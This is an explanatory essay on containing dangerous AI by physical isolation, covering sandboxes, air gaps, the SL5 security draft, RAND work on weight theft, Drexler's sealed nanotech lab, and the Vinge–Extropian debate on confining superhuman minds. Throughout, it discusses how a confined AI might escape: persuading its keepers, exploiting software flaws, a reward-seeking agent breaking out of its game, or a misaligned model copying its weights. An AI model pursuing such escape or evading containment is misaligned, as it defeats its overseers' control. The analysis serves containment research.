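# Containing dangerous AI systems by physical isolation

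## What isolation is meant to stop

Physically isolating artificial intelligence (AI) means running a hazardous AI system, or doing hazardous research, in a place cut off from the rest of the world, so that a failure stays inside. Similarly, governments have long kept computers with secret information off public networks, and biologists have long handled dangerous microbes in laboratories graded by biosafety level.

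An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, not from rules a programmer wrote. An agent is a model set up to act on computers over many steps. It writes code, runs it, reads the result and continues. An agent that goes wrong can change files or send messages before anyone checks. In 2026, agents under test escaped from environments that their developers had meant to contain them.

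The need for isolation first arises in testing. Developers find out what a new system can do, and what it tends to do, mostly by trying it. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) pointed out that testing whether a system is dangerous may itself be dangerous. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as a person across most tasks. They wanted a container in which researchers could run such tests on a system whose abilities and aims were not yet known.

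### From software rules to a sealed site

Containment is the broad term for keeping a system, its copies and its effects inside a chosen boundary. That boundary can consist entirely of software. Physical isolation uses walls, distance and missing connections, so it does not depend on software rules alone. Real designs range from a program with a few restrictions to a building that nothing leaves, and most combine software and physical barriers.

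The sandbox, a light form of isolation, is a restricted computing environment, enforced mainly by software, in which a program can run without free access to other systems. One definition in the *Sandbox* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes a controlled environment that keeps possibly malicious software away from every resource it is not authorised to use. For AI agents, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes this as a limited view of the files, limited network access, and no passwords or keys unless someone grants them. The protection is incomplete if any of the agent's tools runs outside the sandbox or communicates through an unfiltered channel, so much depends on what the designer puts inside the sandbox. Of two agent programs that the paper describes, IronClaw sandboxes the tools that the agent calls directly,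 while NemoClaw sandboxes the whole agent, which removes most of these gaps.

A virtual machine, a complete simulated computer running inside a real one, is a stronger barrier, but it is still software and so has faults. When Babcock and colleagues surveyed the available tools, security researchers were still finding vulnerabilities in leading products of both kinds. Babcock and colleagues proposed layering several barriers so that a fault in one would not compromise the others.

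An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a computer system and the outside. Data can still cross it. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface where no physical connection exists and data pass only by hand, under human control, as when a person carries a disk from one computer to another across a room. NIST's entry for *logical perimeter* is stricter. It extends the boundary to everyone who receives a system's output without a reliable human review, and places the air gap at that review. By this definition, an engineer who runs code from an isolated machine without reading it has connected that machine to the engineer's own computer, even though no cable joins them.

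An air gap can also surround a whole organisation's work. The most detailed public plan of this kind for AI is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from the leading AI companies. Security Level 5 (SL5) is a grade of protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft describes a network with no outside connections, housed in buildings that follow US rules for secret facilities, with double-door entrances and no wireless devices. The network may span several sites joined by encrypted links. It contains smaller zones, called "weight enclaves", which hold the most valuable models and are each confined to a single facility.

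The strictest design is a sealed site with no connections, from which neither data nor equipment comes out. Every other design has at least one permitted channel, a deliberate opening in the boundary, for instance to bring in software or take out results. In the "AI box" of older futurist debate, the only such channel was communication between the confined AI and its keepers. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* page names two challenges in building one: preventing the AI from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing its keepers to let it out.

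### What can get out

"Escape" can mean that any of three things crosses the boundary: a copy of the system, the system's actions on outside machines, or information that changes what people outside do. A barrier that stops one of these may have no effect on another.

Isolation is meant to stop a thief, an employee or the AI system itself from getting a copy of the model's weights out. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run a copy. RAND (2024), a US policy research institute, cited training costs for two leading models of the time, $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy cost far less, under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), and the thief could run it with no restrictions or monitoring. The loss is also permanent, because nobody can recall a file that others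 have duplicated. RAND counted one case, and perhaps a second, in which the weights of one of the strongest models of its day had already been lost this way.

Isolation is meant partly to stop a system from acting on other machines, since it can do harm that way without moving to them. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AI trained to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. It explores the game thoroughly, treats programming errors as part of its world, and uses them to reach the underlying server, where it might discover other copies of the game with low scores. The AI needs no malice and doesn't have to copy its weights anywhere. Any harm would come from what it does to computers that its developers never meant it to touch.

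**Information.** A system's words and designs can affect the world through the people who read them. An operator might follow bad advice, run harmful code in good faith, or agree to loosen the restrictions. Information can also do damage that no person or system intended, because the know-how for building a dangerous system is itself hazardous. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Some of it can leak in a short talk or through a glimpse of a screen.

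A wall is most useful for preventing a copy of the AI system from leaving the site. It keeps intruders away from the machines, lets guards check for storage devices at the door, and, with metal shielding, blocks radio signals. But it doesn't stop traffic through a cable that runs under it or keep employees from leaving with information they remember.

Physical isolation works best against actions taken over a network. Without a connection, a system cannot directly operate outside machines, and nobody can copy its weights out remotely. Two routes remain, because people can still carry disks in or out and can still read the system's output and act on it.

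Restricted output covers the rest, though unevenly. The SL5 draft puts a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long to be feasible even if every other defence failed and nobody noticed the attempt. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, according to RAND. A two-terabyte model would take about six months to leave through a channel limited to one megabit per second, while a ten-page memo would take a fraction of a second. The limit therefore makes copying the weights much harder but does almost nothing to stop a short message, whose effect depends on what it says and who acts on it. Even against copying, the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to cross, an assumption Thiergart and colleagues state. If it is not, they say, other controls have to replace the limit.

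To restrict information, the keepers have to limit what the system may express. Babcock and colleagues suggest that an untrusted system should hold no two-way conversations once it passes some level of intelligence, and that people should treat even its log files with care once it passes a higher level.

### Keeping thieves out, keeping a system in

Security engineers and AI safety researchers often mean opposite things by "securing" a model. The engineers want to stop a thief from getting in, while the safety researchers want to contain a system that might itself act on the outside world. Both may use the same physical barriers.

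Most published work starts with the threat of theft. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. The main adversary in the SL5 draft is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft also classes a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a form of insider threat, since it might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues think much of the defence against states would also help against such a model, but version 0.1 of the draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI and leaves them to later revisions.

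A cap on outbound data slows the copying of weights whether a spy, a bribed employee or the model itself starts the transfer. Background checks, double doors and the rule that two people must be present are much less effective against the model, because they control which people may enter. The model is already inside, running on the machines with legitimate access to whatever its work requires, and the staff read its output because that is what they built it for. Babcock and colleagues observe that an air gap reduces the number of ways in and out but does not protect the test records or the test hardware from a system that tampers with them. The staff can therefore misjudge the system even when the building keeps its contents secret.

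One arrangement in the SL5 draft shows how the two aims can conflict. Experiments conducted by AI models run outside the weight enclaves, in confined environments on the wider isolated network. The draft suggests that, to save outbound capacity, a protected model could send high-level research plans to less capable models to carry out. This is sensible protection against theft, since the weights stay in the enclave and only short texts leave. But it also means that the protected model's plans would routinely cross the innermost boundary, which is a concern if the model's own conduct is the worry.

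A setup can also confine a model fairly well but leave its weights easy to steal. If a researcher runs a model in a good sandbox on a laptop with no network access, anyone who steals the laptop has the weights. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that staff at AI companies still sometimes kept weights on such machines, though she expected the practice to decline. She also argued that developers should treat capable models as a new type of insider, and that strong containment could gain time but could not indefinitely hold a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. She offered no proof of this last judgement, which is part of a long dispute about whether anyone can confine a mind more intelligent than their own.

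### Safe and useless

A computer locked in a vault with no cable, screen or visitors endangers nobody, but nobody can use its work. If it works out a treatment for a disease, someone has to read the result to make the drug. That gives the vault a permitted channel, and its safety then depends on what passes through that channel and how well people check it.

Computer scientists faced this trade-off long before modern AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. Total isolation, under which the program may call on no other program, would prevent this, but Lampson called it "quite impractical", since nearly everything a useful program does involves calling on something else. Even the bill for the service could leak data, because the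 owner has to receive it. A standard form for bills cuts the possible leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and eliminating it takes stronger measures, such as letting the customer work out the bill. For leaks through side effects not intended as communication, Lampson allowed a less strict compromise of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. The cap on outbound data in the SL5 draft applies much the same idea.

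Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they burden the developer. Light measures are about as much of a burden as adopting a software library. Medium ones noticeably slow the system or the work on it. Heavy ones severely reduce the system's usefulness, for example by letting it answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. That restriction would make it very hard for the system to persuade anyone to release it, but also very hard for anyone to study it or profit from it. They judged existing proposals for confining a superintelligent system too burdensome for competing AGI projects, which is a serious objection to any method that works only if developers choose to use it.

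Current plans for real buildings have the same drawbacks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running finished models, with one-way hardware links called data diodes. It says engineers could build these sites now with proven technology and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. Commercial models have to be available online around the clock, which limits how far a company can isolate them. Training one model across several distant sites may be infeasible under the SL5 rules, because large amounts of data would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. Staffing is another constraint. Thiergart doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

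Developers can recover some usefulness by moving more of the work inside the boundary. If the researchers, their tools and the weaker models that run the experiments are all inside, less has to cross it. Lampson's rules also bring more inside, since any program that a confined program calls must be confined too, unless the customer has reason to trust it. This enlarges the contained territory, which is everything inside the boundary, including machines, buildings, staff, copies of the model and shared services. More people then leave each day, more equipment arrives from suppliers, and a single fault in a shared service can affect more of what the boundary is meant to contain.

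The value of physical isolation depends on whether it limits the spread of risk, so that a failure inside does less harm than the same failure would in the open. It also depends on whether isolation can still do this as the isolated area grows from one machine in a locked room to a site where thousands of people and many copies of a model work together.

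## Drexler's sealed laboratory for dangerous machines

The idea of confining a self-spreading technology to a special laboratory entered futurist writing through nanotechnology, the proposed engineering of machines and materials molecule by molecule. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described a thumb-sized laboratory in which anyone could build dangerous machines and from which only information could come out. He was writing about microscopic machines and discussed AI separately in the same chapter, but the "AI box" of later debate also lets only information out.

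### The fear of runaway copies

The central machine in Drexler's book is the assembler, a molecule-sized device that would follow a program to build objects from molecules. It could make almost anything from common materials, including more assemblers. Drexler called machines that copy themselves replicators, and he expected them to become abundant within days of the first success.

Drexler feared that replicators would outcompete living things. Early transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube computers because they had better parts, and he thought replicators could beat organisms for the same reason. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants. Tough artificial bacteria that ate almost anything could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere in days. People in the field called this threat the "gray goo problem".

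Writers worried that self-copying machines might get out of control before the book appeared. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, find such writers in every decade from the 1910s. They quote a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought these machines could end economic scarcity or, used unwisely, offer "a rapid road to ecological disaster". They credit Drexler with being the first to discuss safeguards for molecular-sized replicators.

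Scientists disagree about whether anyone can build a general assembler. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, lists the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, the physicist Richard Jones and the Royal Society among the critics of Drexler's work. Drexler replied that they had misunderstood it. No one has built a general assembler or the sealed laboratory meant to contain it, so the proposal is useful as an argument about containment but provides no evidence of how well containment works.

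Drexler argued for isolating dangerous replicators until developers could build a defence against them. He expected the first developers to be able to make the hazard before the defence, because a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could defeat it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. He thought isolation would be easy, since simple replicators would have no intelligence and nobody would have designed them to escape. Theft worried him more because it meant contending with intelligent opponents.

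For ordinary production, Drexler proposed "limited assemblers", which would make only the goods in their program and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. Scientists and engineers need to program assemblers freely to run experiments and test designs, so he proposed the sealed assembler lab for them.

### The lab from the outside in

The lab looks like a grey plastic computer accessory, with a plug at the bottom and a serial number. A tiny computer above the plug simulates molecules. The user connects the lab to a home computer, sees atoms on the screen as coloured spheres, and moves a simulated arm with a joystick or a program. A real arm inside the lab makes the same moves with real molecules, which the user never touches. The tiny computer checks the real result whenever it needs to correct its calculations.

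The other end of the thumb holds a sphere of nested layers. Sensors on the outside react to any attempt to remove or puncture them. They cover a thick shell of diamond composite, which encloses a layer of heat insulation and a demolition charge about the size of a peppercorn. Inside the charge are a smaller shell and a second layer of sensors facing the workspace, so a breach from either direction sets off the charge. It burns in a fraction of a second, almost as hot as the surface of the Sun, and the diamond shell holds in the pressure. According to Drexler, no dangerous device could survive, because no known or possible material would stay solid at that temperature. The workspace at the centre is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers.

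Fine wires, the lab's permitted channel, carry power and signals through all the layers to the workspace. In his notes, Drexler considers whether a replicator could eat its way out along a wire, and answers that the wires could also act as sensors. If they were made of the most conductive material there is, any foreign segment would raise the resistance and reveal the replicator.

Unlike most secure buildings, the lab is designed to destroy its contents if someone breaks in. Drexler conceded that no fixed wall can withstand "large-scale, organized malice", but he argued that the lab's wall did not have to. An attacker from outside would find only the remains of the fire, and the workspace is too small to contain a large attacker. The sensors could be very sensitive, because a false alarm would destroy only a speck of material and a cheap device. The owner of an AI data centre could hardly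 accept the same arrangement. Destroying the machines after a false alarm would be ruinous, and destroying them after a real escape would do little good if a copy of the weights already existed elsewhere.

Drexler wanted these labs to be everywhere. Children would use the atoms inside as a construction set, hobbyists would exchange programs for building gadgets, and engineers would test new devices. When somebody produced a useful design, the public would review its safety, and limited assemblers could then make it outside the lab. He valued the pause between design and release because it would give people time to notice a deadly surprise.

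### Twenty kilometres of wall

Five years later, in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit defended the idea by arguing that a centimetre of wall around a device one micron across would be like a wall kilometres thick around a person, and just as hard to penetrate.

A centimetre is 10,000 microns, so the wall is 10,000 times as thick as the device is wide. At the same ratio, a wall around a person two metres tall would be 20 kilometres thick.

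The ratio depends on the size of the contents. A hair can be about 100 microns wide, so a device that filled the workspace would have a wall only 100 times its width around it. That is equivalent to a person behind 200 metres of diamond, which is still a formidable barrier. If Drexler meant volume, the 100-to-1 ratio fits his earlier remark that the protective layers act on something about a millionth of their size, because 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. The advantage shrinks in proportion as the contents grow, and disappears long before they reach the size of a building. To keep the original ratio, a computer room ten metres across would need a wall 100 kilometres thick.

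Small size also makes destruction easier. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit pointed out that a spark of static electricity can instantly incinerate a micron-sized device. This ease of destruction probably matters more than the thickness of the wall, which would only delay a device that can dig, especially one that can make more diggers. The delay gives the sensors and the charge time to act. Thickness would not hold back a signal in the same way, because a signal crosses a centimetre of wire as easily as a micron.

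### What the design takes for granted

The lab can work only if the hazard is a physical object. That is a reasonable assumption for replicators, since a file describing an artificial bacterium cannot harm plants. But an AI model's weights are a file, so a lab that freely released information could release the model. Drexler's rule would therefore permit one of the escapes that isolation is supposed to prevent, if it were applied unchanged to AI.

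Destruction also has to be faster than escape. Drexler made a good case that it would be, since the charge has very little to destroy and a simple replicator cannot plan a way around the sensors. The remaining difficulty is detection, because the charge does nothing until a sensor reacts.

Drexler dealt with missed detections through redundancy, using many layers of sensors that make up for one another's flaws. He gave the example of a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. He estimated that the bridge would last about ten years with six cables and more than ten million with ten. According to a note in the web edition, a reader later objected to the arithmetic, but spare cables clearly help a great deal, provided they fail independently. Drexler warned that a dozen spare parts are useless if they share a fatal design error. This is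 a concern for a mass-produced lab, because every unit sold would contain the same error.

The weakest assumption is that the information coming out is harmless. An engineer could use a sealed lab to develop a machine that makes assemblers and could be built with ordinary tools. Every atom of the prototype would stay in the sphere, so the sensors would have nothing to detect. The engineer could then save the design, as the lab allows. Anyone who got the file could build the machine outside and make assemblers with no limits and no diamond shell around them.

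Drexler mentioned this possibility in a note on a separate proposal for the first developers to destroy or lock away their records of how they had made the first assemblers. This would slow imitators, but he expected secrecy to be "at best a stopgap", partly because people might use the sealed labs to develop such machines. The two proposals conflict, because labs available to the whole public would keep producing the kind of knowledge that the first developers were trying to hide.

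Public review does not solve the problem either, because it controls only which designs the limited assemblers will make. Somebody who stole an unrestricted assembler, or developed one independently, could ignore the reviewers and build any design that had come out of a lab. Some of those designs would be replicators. Drexler said people could safely test "even voracious replicators" in the labs, and he wanted contests there between artificial threats and "active shields", his proposed automated defence against them.

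In the 1991 version, a researcher in Texas could conduct experiments over a network in a laboratory in Maine, which its operators would run "with the security and secrecy of a Swiss bank". The operators would have to assure regulators that only information left the lab, and keep their customers' work confidential. They could do both only because nobody would have to examine the information. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit thought the arrangement would still help regulators identify dangerous research, since it would draw a clear line between legitimate and illegitimate work, though they conceded that it might not be the best form of regulation. They also judged deliberate abuse a greater danger than accidents, and the lab would do little to prevent abuse because every design would go to the person who ordered it.

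In all these cases, a person asks for the information and a machine with no aims of its own supplies it. Containment is harder if the system inside can choose what to tell its keepers. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised this objection to confining superhuman minds in 1993.

### Laboratories in orbit

In 1986 Drexler briefly suggested putting such work in space. He wrote that the first developers could contain replicators "behind multiple walls or in laboratories in space", and could eventually test active shields in Earth-like environments in space. He gave no design for either. He also considered distance a brittle defence in the long run, because a replicator might cross it.

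Isaac Asimov made a similar proposal for biology in a lecture from the early 1980s, which NASA published in *The Impact of Science on Society*. He suggested an orbiting laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. His modest example was a strain of a common gut bacterium that had some interesting chemical property but also gave people diarrhoea. He accepted that bacteria could still reach the Earth from orbit, but thought this far less likely than an escape from a laboratory on the ground. He also argued that orbit was morally preferable because the few people at risk would be specialists who knew the dangers and had volunteered, whereas a laboratory on Earth is surrounded by millions of people who have not agreed to the risk.

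NASA, Stanford University and the American Society for Engineering Education had already studied a station of this kind in 1978. Dana Burton, writing for the American Historical Association (2021), describes the plan for an Orbiting Quarantine Facility, which would have examined samples from Mars before they came to Earth. It had five compartments around a hub, with the laboratory apart from the living quarters, and a crew of a leader and four scientists. The planners called their study the Antaeus Report, after the giant in Greek myth who lost his strength when Hercules lifted him off the ground, because they hoped a microbe cut off from Earth's ecosystems would be similarly weak. Burton observes that the plan equated safety with separation, yet one of the tests would have put living cells from Earth into Martian soil. The station was never built. Unlike the thumb-sized lab, it would have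 had a crew who shared the container with the hazard and eventually went home, which was a weakness.

### Designing the hazard out

A replicator that cannot survive outside the laboratory needs little physical containment, and even in 1986 Drexler preferred designing replicators this way to isolating them. Designers could give replicators a counter that stops them after a fixed number of copies, or make them depend on artificial "vitamins" or on conditions found only in a laboratory. Spare copies of their instructions, with machinery to repair errors, would keep them from evolving.

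Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, explained in *Unbounding the Future* why industry would want such machines anyway. A bacterium has to make all twenty amino acids and many other compounds from whatever it finds, and in a hostile world that flexibility is worth almost any sacrifice. In a factory, which supplies its machines with parts, the same ability would waste time and energy. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit proposed that designers should never let a replicator run on a fuel common in nature, so that an escaped one could not refuel itself. They compared building an omnivorous replicator and trusting in a few safeguards to wiring a house with dynamite and relying on the safety catch.

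The Foresight Institute turned these ideas into guidelines in 1999 and 2000. According to Freitas and Merkle, the guidelines rule out artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They also recommend encrypting a device's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. Containment has a smaller role, with the guidelines discouraging mutation only "outside of sealed laboratory conditions". Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps "a bit too cautious" but noted that biologists had relaxed their own rules on recombinant DNA as they gained experience.

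By 2004 Drexler had concluded that manufacturing did not need replicators. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed a desktop factory instead, in which tiny fixed machines make small parts and join them into larger ones. The factory cannot move about, live off natural resources or mutate. A machine taken out of it would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine, but they considered new weapons the more serious problem.

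Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the runaway scenario an "obsolete distraction". He still thought it would have been irresponsible in 1986 to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks, but he regretted the catchy name "grey goo". He wished he had described desktop factories sooner, because a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet would have displaced the image of swarming "nanobugs". He now worried less about accidents than about what people would choose to do with the technology in a world of economic and strategic competition.

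The 2004 argument makes a strong case that nobody would build a runaway replicator by accident. Phoenix's organisation listed five abilities that such a machine would have to combine in one small package. It must travel, protect itself with a shell, carry its own blueprints and computers, break down random chemicals for raw material, and build copies from the result. A factory machine has only the last of these, and nobody adds the other four by mistake. The argument is weaker against deliberate construction. Drexler wrote that nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult engineering, but Phoenix's organisation thought that a blackmailer might. It also worried about irresponsible hobbyists, citing the people who release computer viruses.

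Robert Freitas, Merkle's co-author, discussed the consequences of that gap in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2006). He agreed that designers can make replicators inherently safe, for instance by making them depend on instructions broadcast from outside and on materials that do not occur in nature. But he pointed out that developing a safe version of a technology leaves the dangerous one possible, since the laws of physics permit both. He compared this with fireworks and nuclear explosives, which societies regulate very differently according to the risk. He wanted a ban on the dangerous kinds of replicator, monitoring to catch violations, and defences prepared in advance.

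He opposed a ban on the whole field because he expected it to fail and to hold back the responsible groups that would otherwise develop defences, leaving the world more dangerous. His argument depends heavily on the prediction that a ban would fail, which he supported mainly with general observations about lawbreakers and rogue states. In 2000 he had proposed a narrower moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves. That proposal still treats information as harmless, since it exempts software simulations as "essential preparatory work". A good enough simulation would produce the same kind of design file as Drexler's lab.

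A dangerous ability is easiest to design out when the customer has no use for it. Factory machines, for example, don't need to be able to survive in a forest. This is harder with AI, because the abilities to write code, make plans and persuade people are both dangerous and valuable. Drexler hoped to make advanced AI systems trustworthy rather than remove these abilities. The systems would have internal parts that reject unethical actions, much like a conscience, and separate systems would check one another. In a note he added that not every AI system would have to be trustworthy, as long as some were and could help people plan precautions against the rest.

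## The argument over confining a superhuman mind

Drexler designed his sealed laboratory for machines that cannot plan. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good had already described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity, including planning. Since designing machines is also an intellectual activity, it could design machines better than itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

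That condition is hard to meet, because people would have to know that the machine was docile before they could rely on what it told them about controlling it. If it was not docile, it might give a wrong answer on purpose, and people much less intelligent than the machine might not notice.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and objected that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and thought it would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that such minds would come soon and would threaten the existing order, but argued that people could confine them with rules or physical barriers, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge described this as Good's machine "with a dose of caution".

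He rejected both rules and physical confinement. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a system clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He considered confinement "intrinsically impractical".

### Advice from a fast prisoner

Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves locked in their own houses, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years, as the prisoner experiences them, he had little doubt that the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring freedom. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

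1. The confined mind thinks far faster than its keepers.
2. It can send them information, and they act on some of it.
3. With enough time to think, it can find advice that they will follow and that will also free it.
4. It wants to be free.
5. Therefore, if the keepers go on using its advice, it will get out.

In a revised version from the same year, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote only of "a way to escape". The original wording is more useful because it shows the escape happening through the communication that the keepers allow. Even perfect physical confinement can fail this way, since the keepers carry out the confined mind's plan for it.

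If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its keepers, a year for the prisoner takes about 32 seconds of the keepers' time. A keeper who goes home for the night leaves the prisoner alone for many centuries of its own time. Vinge thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would be more than 57,000 years to the prisoner.

The ratio of a million was only his example, and the situation changes considerably at lower ratios. It also changes if one counts what the prisoner can learn as well as how long it can think. The last column below assumes that a keeper types 40 words a minute to the prisoner without stopping.

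| Speed of the mind relative to its keepers | Its time during one minute of theirs | Its time during eight hours of theirs | Words it receives per year of its own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 minutes | 3.3 days | 2.1 million |
| 1,000 times | 17 hours | 11 months | 21,000 |
| 1 million times | 1.9 years | 910 years | 21 |

At Vinge's ratio, the prisoner has more than two weeks to consider each word but receives only about a sentence a year. With that much time, it can infer a lot from a little evidence, but it cannot learn facts that the evidence does not contain. Nobody can deduce from first principles who the keepers are, what they will believe or how the computers outside work. Influencing people also tends to take trial and error. Each trial happens at the keepers' pace, and a failed one may make them suspicious.

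This difficulty is easy to miss in the thought experiment because the prisoner is the reader, an adult who has lived among people and knows what they want. A mind that had known only the inside of the house would be at a much greater disadvantage. An AI trained on a large collection of human writing is closer to Vinge's prisoner, since it already knows about the outside. Speed alone does not give the prisoner what it needs, but speed combined with that knowledge might.

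Vinge himself doubted how much speed alone could achieve. He called fast thinking at a human level "weak superhumanity" and wondered whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He considered "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind, the more realistic guide to the future. Presumably he meant the house as the easy case, since a better mind could escape if a merely fast one could. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on the fast mind being able to escape, and a fast person still has a person's limits.

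Vinge's argument does not account for the keepers' freedom to work slowly. They can spend a month checking one piece of advice while the prisoner waits some 80,000 years of its own time. How much this helps them depends on what they ask for. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, and a simple program can check a proof written in a suitable form. A new drug or a large piece of industrial software is harder to check, and any harm may appear late. Vinge's argument is therefore much stronger against keepers who ask for designs and strategies than against those who ask for factors.

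He gave no argument that the mind would want to leave. That assumption comes from the comparison to a human prisoner, and Good's docile machine would be an exception. But the argument may not depend on the mind wanting freedom as an end in itself. The Super Mario player that Babcock and colleagues imagined would leave its game only for the sake of its score.

Vinge's claim that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" is therefore too strong. He showed that confinement is weak when the mind already knows a lot about people and its keepers act on advice they cannot check. Anyone who built such a mind for profit would probably face both conditions.

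### The Extropians take it up

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Good and Drexler, to comment on Vinge's ideas for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did so, but not Good or Drexler. Two weeks of open discussion followed in September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would transform human life.

The commentators argued mostly about how quickly superhuman minds would change the world and whether people could understand them, rather than confinement. Some of their points still apply to Vinge's prisoner. One commentator pointed out that a very fast mind of human quality would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Another thought that giving a computer model of an insect a million times the speed and memory would produce only many very fast insects.

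Confinement came up on the list that December, in a thread called *Singularity: AI Morality*. Hanson (1998) had suggested creating many different AIs, watching how they treated one another in "contained environments", repeatedly selecting those that behaved morally, and releasing them once their good behaviour seemed stable. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, replied that whatever people could safely contain "isn't any sort of AI that we need to worry about". He thought that running many real superintelligences would only make it certain that one would go mad and break out.

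Hanson answered that great powers would develop from smaller ones. Before the great powers existed, people could try to make the smaller ones moral and hope that their descendants would inherit some of that morality. He added that Yudkowsky's preferred alternative, writing millions of lines of laws into the system, had the same limitation, because people could only do it to a smaller power, which might later remove the laws. Yudkowsky was right that Hanson's method would fail on a full superintelligence, but Hanson had proposed starting with smaller powers.

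Another member, Brian Atkins, asked whether a superintelligence would break out no matter what anyone did, an idea he found a little far-fetched. Yudkowsky gave four reasons to expect trouble. Even programming languages designed for security had flaws. A superintelligence that fully understood human persuasion could probably manipulate its keepers. It might find physical effects that nobody had thought to guard against. The protective layers would also slow the AI down, perhaps a thousandfold, and less scrupulous groups would then have a working AI ten years earlier. He put the chance that everything would go right at "maybe" 5 per cent, though he apparently meant the number as a figure of speech.

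His ten-year figure assumes that computer speed doubles every year, since a thousandfold slowdown is about ten doublings. At one doubling every eighteen months, a common estimate at the time, the delay would be fifteen years. This objection is about incentives and would hold even if the container were perfect. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues raised the same worry about competing projects.

Billy Brown (1998) gave six reasons of his own for doubting that confinement would work. Three concerned computer security: nobody had yet made a fully secure system, a superintelligence would need more complicated systems, and the superintelligence would be a better programmer than its guards. The other three concerned people: somebody has to talk to the system to learn what it is like, a court might decide that it is a person, and the public might take its side. He added that he had thought of all this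 in fifteen minutes, and asked what a far greater intelligence would come up with.

Atkins replied by imagining a corporation that builds a secure facility for its AI, much like a modern isolated site. The corporation cuts the AI off from the internet and every other computer, and imposes very strict procedures on the staff who deal with it. This answers much of what Brown and Yudkowsky had said about software, because a flaw in a program is less useful to a system with no network to reach, but it does much less to address the risk that staff will release the AI. Dan Fabulich (1998) thought the superintelligence would not need to defeat the security, only to convince a few of the people with the power to release it.

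Brown asked what the corporation would do with the confined AI. If it wrote programs that no human could understand, they would have to run on computers outside the vault, and if it designed machines, somebody would have to build them. He conceded that the owners might get something useful from an AI that was "merely Transhuman", meaning somewhat beyond human ability, but he expected every output from a full superintelligence to be a trap.

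Nobody in these exchanges had any evidence, and a list of ways a container might fail gives little indication of how likely each failure is. A designer could also read Brown's fifteen-minute list and prepare for everything on it. His question about use is harder to answer. Atkins's corporation wanted its AI in order to beat its rivals, so it had to take the results out of the vault.

A year later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: purpose of AIs*, considered a weaker opponent, with sixteen times a human's processing power and four times the intelligence. If it were on an isolated computer that could only display text, and he was determined not to release it, he thought it "might be a fair fight" for a time, though he expected to lose eventually if he kept talking to it. But he said that in real life he would let the AI out at once, because he was its friend. The procedures of Atkins's facility would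 also need to deal with the possibility that an operator might want to release the AI before it had said anything.

### The AI-box games

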